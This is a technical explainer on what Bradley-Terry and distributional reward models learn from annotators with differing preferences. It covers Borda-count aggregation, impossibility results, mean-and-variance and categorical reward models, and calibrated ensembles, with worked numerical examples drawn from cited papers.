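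Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the reward margins, not just the order of the responses, because the policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), up to a common factor. Suppose two Bradley-Terry models learn from the half-indifferent population, one from all three pairs and the other only from a against b and b against c. Both rank the responses correctly, but the margin between a and c is 1.26 in the first model and 1.60 in the second. If a and c start out equally likely and β is 0.5, the optimal policy produces a about 12 times as often as c under the first model and about 25 times as often under the second.

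## What does a Bradley-Terry reward model learn when annotators want different things?

When annotators want different things, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks each response by how often it beats the others, averaged over all annotators. This ranking is often sensible, but it can ignore how much annotators care about the outcome, and it can change depending on which comparisons developers collect.

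### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator applied, the date, and random errors of judgement, so the term covers label noise as well as differences of taste.

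Context is hidden only if the model can't infer it from the text. Anthropic asked annotators to judge some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that models trained on both could infer from the prompt which criterion applied, because most prompts in the harm set were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the criterion, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the other criterion.

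They then tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. Training on the mixture necessarily produced some compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness, even though nobody had decided what it should be.

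### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to annotators with different preferences ranks responses by Borda count, if annotators compare every pair equally often and the model can give each response any score. A response's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another response from the comparison data.

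The proof starts from the fact that at the lowest possible loss, a small change to any score no longer helps. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) to zero gives:

Σ_c [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0

The sum runs over every other response c, and p(a, c) is the share of annotators who prefer a to c. The equation requires the model's predicted win rate for a, averaged over its opponents, to equal a's actual average win rate. A higher score raises the predicted win rate against every opponent, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

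An example from the same paper shows how this can go wrong. Response a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the other 40%. Response b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the remaining 10%, all of whom get 0 from a. Response c is worth 2 to everyone. People always vote for the response worth more to them.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 46% |
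| a over c | 60% | 74% |
| b over c | 90% | 76% |

The model gets all three shares wrong, but its average win rates are correct: 60% for a, 65% for b and 25% for c. It therefore ranks b first, even though most people prefer a to b and a's average utility is 6, compared with 2.8 for b.

The mistake also lowers accuracy. The model's ranking matches 63.3% of labels, while a ranking that puts *a* first would match 70%, the accuracy ceiling. These preferences contain no cycle, so a single set of scores could reach the ceiling, but minimizing the standard loss gives a different set.

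Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If just over a sixth of a's supporters falsely said they preferred c to b, b's average win rate would fall below 60% and a would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a case in which the learned order matches the order of average utility. Each person's utility for a response is the population average plus a personal deviation, and in this case the deviations are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one, such as a normal distribution with a fixed spread. Of two responses, the one with the higher average is then preferred in most direct comparisons between them and does at least as well against every other response, so its Borda count is higher. The condition fails when some responses divide people more than others, as response a does in the example.

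### A minority with more at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often.

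Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, because it wastes their time, and the poorer 20% gain 10. The average gain is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units. But if students vote in their own interest, only 20% prefer the response that mentions the grant, and the Bradley-Terry model gives that response a margin of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. The vote and the margin would be the same even if the poorer students gained 1,000 units.

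If students instead made random errors of the kind the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the richer ones would vote for the grant information 27% of the time and the poorer ones almost always. It would get 41.5% of the votes overall, so it would still lose. Because the poorer students would already vote for it almost every time, caring more about the outcome would barely change the total.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe this effect as a set of weights. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and that the differences between responses are normally distributed. The standard fit then points in the same direction as a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so people with firmer preferences get less weight. The variance is 0.25 on a pair where someone is undecided, and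 about 0.01 where they choose the same response 99% of the time.

Aouad and colleagues propose a loss that counts only whether the higher-scored response won. This loss recovers the ranking of responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for each person who deviates in one direction, another deviates equally in the other. They tested it on AI stand-ins calibrated to real people, without requiring symmetry. The reward model disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons, down from 12%.

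The new loss function would rank response a first in the three-response example, since that ranking matches the most labels. It wouldn't help the poorer students, because their gains are much larger than anyone else's losses and the deviations are far from symmetric.

### How noise changes the result

A compromise response can also win even if nobody likes it much. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader who want summaries of different lengths.

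| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility to type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Types A and C each prefer the medium summary to the short one by 1 unit, so under the Bradley-Terry formula they choose it 73.1% of the time. Type B prefers the short summary by 3 units and chooses the medium one only 4.7% of the time. Averaged over the three types, the medium summary beats the short one 50.3% of the time, and by symmetry it beats the long one equally often. The medium summary therefore narrowly ranks first, even though it has the lowest average utility.

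The fitted margin is only 0.013, so a policy trained with a strong KL penalty would treat the three lengths almost equally, but best-of-n would still pick the medium summary every time.

The vote is more misleading here when the annotators are less noisy. If they made no errors, types A and C would always choose the medium summary over the short one, and it would win 67% of the time. If their errors were twice as large as the standard model assumes, the medium summary would win only 47.6% of the time and come last, as it should.

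Noise in annotators' votes helps show how strongly they feel, because the logistic curve is almost straight near its middle. When errors are large, a preference of 3 units moves the probability of a vote nearly three times as far from 50% as a preference of 1 unit, but when errors are small, both preferences produce a near-certain vote. More careful annotators can therefore make the learned ranking worse, even though they raise the accuracy ceiling. The benefit of noise depends on people making fewer errors when they care more, so an annotator who clicks at random on every pair adds no information about how strongly they feel.

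### The choice of comparisons

A response's Borda count depends on which other responses it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues show how sensitive the count can be to this choice, using an example with two equally common types of user and three responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility to type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

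Response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2% of direct comparisons, but response 1 beats response 3 in 57.5% of comparisons, while response 2 beats it in only 52.0%. If responses 1 and 2 are sampled equally often, response 2 has the higher Borda count when response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but response 1 has the higher count when response 3 makes up 4%. The ranking changes even though the annotators' preferences stay the same, and unlimited data would not remove this effect.

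To see whether this matters for real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer was sampled could alter the Borda order on 306 questions (20%) and the top answer on 136 (9%). For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the order. On a question about buying an electric car, the Borda count ranked the third of four answers first, although each political group ranked it only second or third.

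These percentages may not apply to preference data on chatbot responses, because they come from survey answers and the utilities depend on an assumed model of choice. The order was also stable on four fifths of the questions.

Near-identical responses can have a similar effect. In the example with a, b and c, adding a close copy of c would raise b's average win rate from 65% to 73% and leave a's at 60%. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method is vulnerable to such copies and propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. This matters in practice because language models often give similar answers to the same prompt.

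The simple Borda result no longer applies in real datasets, where some pairs of responses appear far more often than others and different responses face different opponents. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the training loss is lowest for the Bradley-Terry model closest in KL divergence to the actual preference shares, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. If nobody compared a with c, for example, the model could fit the other two shares exactly and would correctly rank a first.

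A perfect fit does not show that annotators share one utility. Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers sometimes build pairs by taking the preferred response from a good generator and the rejected one from a bad generator. If the two responses are sampled independently, the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly. A response's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one, regardless of what people would have thought of it.

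### Why more votes can't reveal average utility

No method can always tell from anonymous comparisons which response has the higher average utility, no matter how many comparisons it uses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations that vote identically. In the first, half the people gain 3 from response b and half lose 1. In the second, half gain 1 and half lose 3. Both populations split 50/50 on whether b is better than nothing, but b's average utility is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. A method that uses only the votes must give the same answer for both populations, so it will be wrong about one of them.

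The annotators in that proof never make errors, but the problem remains when they do. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with only two responses and two annotators who each follow the Bradley-Terry model, the estimate of average utility can be wrong by any amount. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to any preference model in which the choice probability changes smoothly with utility.

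A 60/40 split in favour of response A could come from any of the following populations. The last column is the average utility of A minus that of B.

| Population | Chance that a person repeats their choice | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone slightly prefers A but wavers | 52% | +0.4 |
| 60% prefer A by 6, 40% prefer B by 12 | Nearly 100% | −1.2 |
| 60% prefer A by 12, 40% prefer B by 6 | Nearly 100% | +4.8 |
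| 20% prefer A by 6, 80% are indifferent | 60% | +1.2 |

A retest would separate the wavering population from the two firmly divided ones. It would hardly help distinguish the divided populations from each other, even though average utility favours B in one and A in the other. People with a margin of 6 already make the same choice more than 99% of the time, so those with a margin of 12 can't be much more consistent.

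*What Does Disagreement Mean?* works out which populations of annotators could produce a given split. For a 60/40 split, the share with no preference could be anywhere from zero to 80%. Letting annotators abstain would reveal that share. Developers need abstention data as well as retests to choose sensibly between cleaning the labels, personalising the model and asking for more information.

### What other data can reveal

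If a person's utility is a weighted sum of features such as relevance and style, enough varied choices by that person reveal the weights. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, warn that the number of choices must grow with the number of features, which is very large in a realistic reward model. With only two choices per person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much the margins vary between people, which is enough for a partial correction.

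*Annotator identities.* If developers know which type each annotator belongs to, they can fit a reward model for each type and average the scores. Shirali and colleagues also found a way to learn average utility from unanimous votes. Suppose one reader of each type compares the medium summary with the short one. The odds that all three choose medium, rather than all three choosing short, are the product of their individual odds:

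e¹ × e⁻³ × e¹ = e⁻¹

The exponents add, so the result depends on total utility. Among unanimous trios, the medium summary wins only 27% of the time, which gives the correct order, but only 9% of trios are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of annotator, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the right answer must discard the split votes.

In a test with simulated readers who preferred long, short or medium-length text, using unanimous votes raised the reward model's agreement with average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%. These votes came from resampling each simulated reader's choice until all three agreed, which would be impractical with people.

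*Choices among three or more responses.* Suppose half the annotators assign short, medium and long summaries utilities of 0, 2 and 4, and the other half assign them 4, 2 and 0. Annotators then split 50/50 on every pair, as they would if nobody cared about length. But when they pick the best of three, they choose the medium summary only 12% of the time, compared with 33% if they were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues use an econometric theorem from 2012 to show that such choices can reveal the whole distribution of utilities, even if each person makes only one choice. The theorem requires that utilities are weighted sums of known features, that the responses vary enough, and that the responses annotators see don't depend on their tastes.

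Using three-way choices instead of pairs improved accuracy only modestly in their experiment. They simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and trained a separate model for each group the algorithm found. Accuracy for the two opposed groups was 51.5% and 55.0% with pairs, and 58.4% for both with three-way choices. That was still far below the 76% to 77% reached when the algorithm was given each annotator's type. InstructGPT's training loss broke its labelers' rankings into pairs, and so lost the extra information that larger comparisons provide.

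If annotators rate each response at its exact utility to them, a model trained to minimise squared error learns the average utility. In the college example, ratings of −1 and 10 would produce the correct score of 1.2. Real ratings are less reliable, as the inconsistent scores in PRISM show. People may also use the scale differently, or exaggerate to pull the average their way.

Choice-based methods avoid rating scales but have a similar problem, because they infer the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses. A careful annotator with a mild preference may choose more consistently than a careless one with a strong preference. If the model assumes that both make errors of the same size, it will estimate that the careful annotator has the stronger preference.

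### Is average utility the right target?

The usual argument for average utility is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Aouad and colleagues cite. Average utility counts everyone's gains and losses equally, and it explains why the chatbot should mention the Pell Grant.

Shirali and colleagues also argue that choices between responses reveal only differences in a person's utilities, not where that person's scale starts. Suppose Ana prefers A to B by 2, and Ben prefers B to A by 1. On average, A is better by 0.5 wherever their scales start. But a rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person could pick either response, depending on where the scales start. If Ana's utilities for A and B are 7 and 5 and Ben's are 0 and 1, the rule picks B. If Ana's are 2 and 0 and Ben's are 5 and 6, it picks A. Shirali and colleagues prove that, among rules that score each response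 using only people's utilities for that response, only weighted sums make the same choice wherever the scales start.

The restriction matters because a fairness rule can instead compare each person's outcome with their own best option. Ana would lose 2 if the system chose B, and Ben would lose 1 if it chose A, so minimising the largest loss favours A regardless of where each person's scale starts. Chidambaram and colleagues use such a rule.

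Average utility can also give too much power to people with extreme preferences. If 5% of users gain 30 from a response and the other 95% each lose 1, the average is a gain of 0.55, so the response wins against the wishes of almost everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous. The Borda count limits the group's influence because it ignores how strong each preference is, which is also why it ignores how badly poorer students need the grant.

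Developers can apply some other voting rules to the same anonymous data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pairwise shares are enough to calculate the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the three-response example, it would rank response a first. Among rules that award points for each position in a person's ranking, only the Borda count can be calculated from pairwise shares. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the outcome depends on what the ballot asks as well as how the votes are combined.

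Shirali and colleagues prefer average utility but regard the choice of rule as a social and political question. A policymaker might reasonably give more weight to disadvantaged people, and in some settings people may not have stable utilities to average. Shirali and colleagues also argue that even a policy trained on a correctly estimated average is only a decision-making tool, and that nobody should treat its answers as evidence of what the population wants.

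## What does a distributional reward model predict, and does it work?

A distributional reward model predicts a range of rewards for each response, so it can represent a response that some people love and others dislike. In published tests, these models predict people's choices about as accurately as ordinary reward models do, and they are somewhat better at identifying the pairs of responses that divide annotators.

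### The same narrow win for two different reasons

Suppose annotators' rewards for response A follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, so nearly everyone finds it decent. Response B has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 2, so opinions of it vary widely. If the two rewards are independent, B's reward minus A's has mean 0.2 and standard deviation √(0.2² + 2²), or 2.01. The share of annotators who prefer B is:

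P(B preferred to A) = Φ(0.2 / 2.01) = 54%

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A Bradley-Terry model can represent this result only as a small margin, ln(0.54/0.46), or 0.16. It would give the same margin to a response C with mean 1.03 and standard deviation 0.2. C also beats A 54% of the time, but because people can barely tell the two apart. The model therefore treats B and C alike, even though 27% of annotators give B a negative reward and almost none give C one.

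A mean-and-variance reward model outputs two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The version that Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023 learns from comparisons by lowering this loss:

loss = −log Φ( (μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(σ(chosen)² + σ(rejected)²) )

With the values above, the loss is 0.62 if the annotator chooses B and 0.78 if the annotator chooses A. If the model wrongly gave B a standard deviation of 0.2, it would predict a 76% chance of the annotator choosing B, and the loss would be 1.43 if the annotator chose A. Split votes therefore push the predicted spread up, although moving the two means closer would also lower the loss.

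Zhang and colleagues, who coded the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, changed this loss to use the strength of each preference. In their version, a difference in reward of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model predicts how often annotators will give each answer, and training minimises the KL divergence between these predictions and the actual votes. The graded answers separate the two narrow wins:

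| Annotator's answer | B against A | C against A |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 20% | 0% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 3% |
| Tie | 20% | 92% |
| Other response slightly better | 18% | 5% |
| Other response significantly better | 26% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues also drop the assumption that an annotator's rewards for the two responses are independent. They assume a higher correlation during training for pairs with more tie votes, because someone who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other.

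A categorical reward model instead outputs a probability for each of several possible scores. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to match the distribution of annotators' ratings from 1 to 5. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained theirs on comparisons alone. To compute the loss, they added the probability that the chosen response scored higher to half the probability of a tie, then took the negative log of the sum.

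Categorical reward models can represent annotators who split into two camps. Suppose everyone rates A at 3, while 54% of people rate B at 5 and the rest rate it at 1. B wins 54% of the time. A normal distribution fitted to B's ratings would peak at their average of 3.16, near 3, which nobody gave B.

### Disagreement or too little data?

A wide predicted distribution is meant to show that people disagree, not that the model lacks data. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that the spread can remain even with unlimited data.

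*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable a label is, to separate annotator disagreement from uncertainty due to scarce data. Suppose a model has too little data to tell whether 90% or 10% of annotators prefer A, and considers both equally likely. It then predicts a 50% chance that the next annotator prefers A, so the next label has one bit of entropy, the same as a fair coin flip. Learning the true share would reduce this to 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits come from scarce data, and more labels would remove them.

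If the model has already learned that annotators split evenly, the full bit of entropy in its prediction comes from their disagreement, and more labels won't reduce it. That prediction is correct, even though the model's guesses about individual annotators will be wrong half the time.

Researchers can also measure uncertainty from scarce data and disagreement among annotators directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) trains several models to estimate the value of the same action and measures the uncertainty from scarce data by the variance of their estimates. It measures disagreement by the variance of several human ratings of that action. Enough data should make the models' estimates converge but may not bring the ratings any closer together.

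### Finding the divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of their two datasets and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each. The standard models gave similar margins to pairs that annotators disagreed on and pairs they agreed on. For example, a model trained to predict average ratings in HelpSteer2 gave an average margin of 1.57 to pairs with an agreed winner, 1.34 to pairs where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 to pairs that most annotators considered tied.

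Training on every annotator's label, rather than the majority label, did not solve the problem, because it reduced the model's confidence both on pairs with an agreed winner and on agreed ties. For a Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref, the average predicted probability that the favoured response would win fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs with an agreed winner, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties.

Zhang and colleagues use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a model detects divided pairs. It equals the probability that the model rates a random divided pair as more likely to be divided than a random agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

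Suppose a detector treats a small margin as a sign that annotators disagree. Two divided pairs have margins of 0.3 and 1.1, and three agreed pairs have margins of 0.8, 1.5 and 2.0. A divided pair can be matched with an agreed one in six ways, and the divided pair has the smaller margin in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Zhang and colleagues used this small-margin rule for the standard models. For the mean-and-variance models, they subtracted a multiple of the two standard deviations from the margin, so that either a small margin or a large spread would indicate disagreement. For the categorical model, they used the predicted probabilities of the extreme ratings, 1 and 5.

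| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Categorical | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

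The new mean-and-variance model matches the accuracy of the best Bradley-Terry model on both datasets. Higher accuracy would have been surprising, since neither model is given the annotator's identity and both have the same accuracy ceiling. The 2023 loss did badly here, but it worked on Anthropic's data, where Siththaranjan and colleagues measured 68.4% accuracy on helpfulness, against 68.2% for the standard loss.

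The improvement in detection is modest. An AUROC of 0.615 means that, given one divided pair and one agreed pair, the model picks out the divided one about 61% of the time. If 11% of the test pairs were strongly divided, as in MultiPref as a whole, the standard error is about 0.04, so the gap between 0.615 and 0.458 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Part of that gap may come from the rule that Zhang and colleagues applied to the standard models, which treated a small margin as a sign of division. Under this rule, an AUROC below 0.5 means that divided pairs tend to have larger margins than agreed ones. Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter model that outputs single scores, had an AUROC of 0.400 on MultiPref, so the opposite rule would have scored 0.600. Agreed ties could explain the low AUROC if the test counted them as agreed pairs, because they have the smallest margins of all.

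*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found a related weakness in models that predict how much people's ratings will vary. The models ranked items by disagreement roughly correctly, but their predictions clustered in the middle of the range, so they barely distinguished moderately contested items from highly contested ones. Models trained to predict the full distribution of ratings often tracked human variance better than models trained to predict variance directly, perhaps because a variance calculated from a few ratings is very noisy.

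### Measuring hidden context in a whole dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the predicted distributions to estimate how much hidden context a dataset contains. Their measure is the explained variance:

r² = variance of the predicted means / (variance of the predicted means + average predicted variance)

If the means have a variance of 3 and the average predicted variance is 1, r² is 0.75, so the response text explains three quarters of the variation in reward and hidden context accounts for the rest.

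The first test of the models used artificial data in which the location of the hidden context was known. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip decided whether the utility was double the number or zero. The models correctly predicted wide distributions for the options whose utility depended on the coin flip.

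They then trained models on Anthropic's helpfulness labels, its harmlessness labels, and both together.

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmless | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both kinds of model give the combined data the lowest r², as expected, because the combined labels follow two criteria and the models have no information about which one applied. The ranking of the datasets is more trustworthy than the r² values, which depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. For the same helpfulness data, the two models' values differ by 0.26.

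The r² of 0.89 is also too high to describe the annotators' choices. If annotators compared randomly drawn responses with equal spread, an r² of 0.89 would imply that 89% of labels favour the response with the higher mean. A standard reward model trained on the same labels reached only 72.6% accuracy. One likely reason is that r² includes differences between answers to different prompts, which annotators never compared.

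### Why comparisons can't separate mean from variance

Each comparison gives information only about the ratio inside the loss, which is the difference in means divided by the combined spread. If all the means and standard deviations in the opening example are multiplied by 10, A has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, B has mean 12 and standard deviation 20, and B still wins 54% of the time. Adding 5 to both means also leaves the win rate unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that no amount of comparison data can rule out either change.

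In practice, the multiplier could be different for every prompt, because annotators compare responses only to the same prompt. A wide predicted spread on one prompt therefore need not mean more disagreement than a narrow spread on another. If a prompt has only two responses, the data can't show which of them divides people, because swapping the standard deviations of A and B leaves B's share at 54%.

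Richer comparisons can remove some of the ambiguity. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that a learned scale and the reward differences can both be recovered only if comparisons within a prompt are linked. In its example, A is compared with B, B with C, and A with C, with a known margin for each comparison. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that the means and correlations of normally distributed utilities can't be identified from choices between two responses, but can be from choices of the best of three.

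Fang and colleagues use ratings instead. For each response, they ask whether its reward exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. For response B, 73% of annotators would be above the first and 34% above the second. In a standard normal distribution, these shares correspond to z₁ = 0.6 and z₂ = −0.4, so:

σ = (2 − 0) / (z₁ − z₂) = 2 / 1.0 = 2

μ = 0 + σ × z₁ = 2 × 0.6 = 1.2

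Two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns, and solving them recovers B's original mean and standard deviation. The method is less precise for response A because nearly every annotator would place it between the thresholds, which is enough to conclude that the spread is small but not to calculate its size.

The training loss is the usual comparison loss, with soft labels, plus a smaller term for predicting whether each response falls below, between or above the thresholds. In a simulation with known means and standard deviations, the combined loss recovered both, while training on comparisons alone did not. The fixed cut-offs in Zhang and colleagues' graded labels help in a similar way, because defining a significant preference as a difference of at least 1.5 sets the unit of reward.

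### How much comes from the extra labels?

Preference datasets rarely include threshold ratings, so Fang and colleagues generated them with three AI models: a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each model's scores.

The table gives their results for reward models with 8 billion parameters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Predicting 50% every time scores 0.25.

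| Model | Training data | RewardBench accuracy | PPE Preference accuracy | PPE Preference Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 69.0% | 59.9% | 0.275 |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | MultiPref | 72.6% | 60.4% | 0.234 |
| Mean and variance, comparisons only | MultiPref | 78.3% | 60.9% | 0.233 |
| With Skywork ratings | MultiPref | 82.9% | 61.3% | 0.228 |
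| With DeepSeek-V4-Pro ratings | MultiPref | 80.7% | 60.5% | 0.232 |
| With DeepSeek-V4-Flash ratings | MultiPref | 83.1% | 61.0% | 0.230 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 85.1% | 60.0% | 0.235 |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Mean and variance, comparisons only | HelpSteer2 | 88.2% | 60.4% | 0.247 |
| With Skywork ratings | HelpSteer2 | 88.0% | 61.5% | 0.230 |
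| With DeepSeek-V4-Pro ratings | HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 61.8% | 0.234 |
| With DeepSeek-V4-Flash ratings | HelpSteer2 | 87.6% | 61.3% | 0.229 |

On MultiPref, the ratings raise the mean-and-variance model's RewardBench accuracy by 2 to 5 points, while its accuracy on the human votes in PPE Preference changes by less than half a point. On HelpSteer2, the ratings make almost no difference to RewardBench accuracy but raise PPE Preference accuracy by about 1 point.

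These gains must come from the information in the extra ratings or from steadier training. Fixing the scale of the rewards can't explain them by itself, because the scale doesn't affect the ranking of two responses or the predicted share of votes.

Most of the models that supplied those ratings were much stronger than the models they helped to train. On RewardBench, the Skywork model scores 93.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 86.1%. But the trained models did more than copy the ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 81.7% on RewardBench and 57.6% on PPE Preference, and the model trained on MultiPref with Flash's ratings beat Flash on both. Training a Bradley-Terry model with the same ratings would show how much the variance contributes, but Fang and colleagues did not do this.

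The AI ratings also don't meet the theorem's main condition. In the calculation for response B, the shares of 73% and 34% come from many annotators, and the gap between the shares shows how much the annotators differ. A single AI judge gives only one opinion of each response. A model fitted to such ratings may learn a wide spread wherever the judge's score is hard to predict, even if people agree. Fang and colleagues show that the ratings make the predicted means and standard deviations less correlated, but in their tests on real data they don't compare the predicted spread with the annotators' actual disagreement.

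Soft labels accounted for most of the improvement in calibration on MultiPref, without changing the form of the model's output. The Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels was so overconfident that its Brier score was worse than that of a constant 50% prediction. Soft labels lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.234, and the best distributional model reached 0.228. On HelpSteer2, however, soft labels made the score slightly worse.

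### Ensembles that match the vote

Another option is to train several ordinary reward models and treat each one as a voter. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call an ensemble pairwise calibrated when the share of its members that prefer a response matches the share of annotators who do. They measure the error as:

calibration error = average of (ensemble's vote share − annotators' preference share)²

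If 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, five equally weighted reward models match that split exactly when three of them score A higher and two score B higher. These differences between models should persist however much training data is added, unlike those in an ensemble that measures uncertainty from scarce data. Unlike a single set of scores, the ensemble can also represent cycles, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

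A small ensemble can approximate the annotators' preferences well, just as a small poll can describe a large population. If a share p of all annotators prefers one response, the vote share among k randomly drawn annotators has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one group of k has an error no larger than the average, so some ensemble of 25 reward functions has a calibration error of at most 0.01, or a typical miss of no more than 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that the required ensemble size grows only in proportion to 1/error and does not depend on the total number of annotators.

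Finding a perfect ensemble is much harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even with one prompt, a finite list of responses and the exact preference share for every pair, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P equals NP. An efficient method could also determine whether a set of vote shares could come from a population with consistent rankings, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

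They therefore build ensembles one reward model at a time. The first model learns the vote shares. Each later model learns the gap between the annotators' share and the share the current ensemble predicts, and the procedure then readjusts all the weights. They trained eight reward models this way on each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a multi-annotator part of Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data, and PersonalLLM, in which ten reward models stood in for annotators.

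Ensembles of two to four members had a lower calibration error than any single reward model could achieve. However, this comparison treats the single model as one voter that gives 100% of its vote to the response it prefers. Let m be the share of annotators in the majority on a pair. The best single voter has an error of (1 − m)², while always predicting an even split has an error of (m − 1/2)². The first minus the second is:

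(1 − m)² − (m − 1/2)² = 3/4 − m

A constant prediction of 50% therefore beats the best single voter whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so on those datasets the ensembles passed a test that a constant prediction would also pass. Their success is more informative on PersonalLLM and the Reddit data, where the averages are 76% and 84%. Comparing the ensembles with the probabilities from a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels would have been a stricter test.

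The measured errors also include noise from the small number of votes. On a pair that splits 60/40, the vote share among four annotators has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 4, or 0.06. An ensemble that predicted the split perfectly would therefore still appear to have an error of 0.06 on that pair. This noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error, so it doesn't change which ensemble is best on average.

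The members learned different preferences. When Halpern and colleagues had them rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, the rankings differed noticeably, though less for the Reddit data. These differences may not match real groups of people, because many populations could produce the same vote shares.

A calibrated ensemble could also contain a member whose preferences almost everyone would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that such outliers can be removed without much damage to calibration, but the guarantee is of little use when annotators are very divided. One version counts a reward function as an outlier only if it contradicts annotators more than three times as often as the best possible function does. On MultiPref, the best possible function contradicts at least 37% of votes, and three times that is more than 100%, so no function could count as an outlier.

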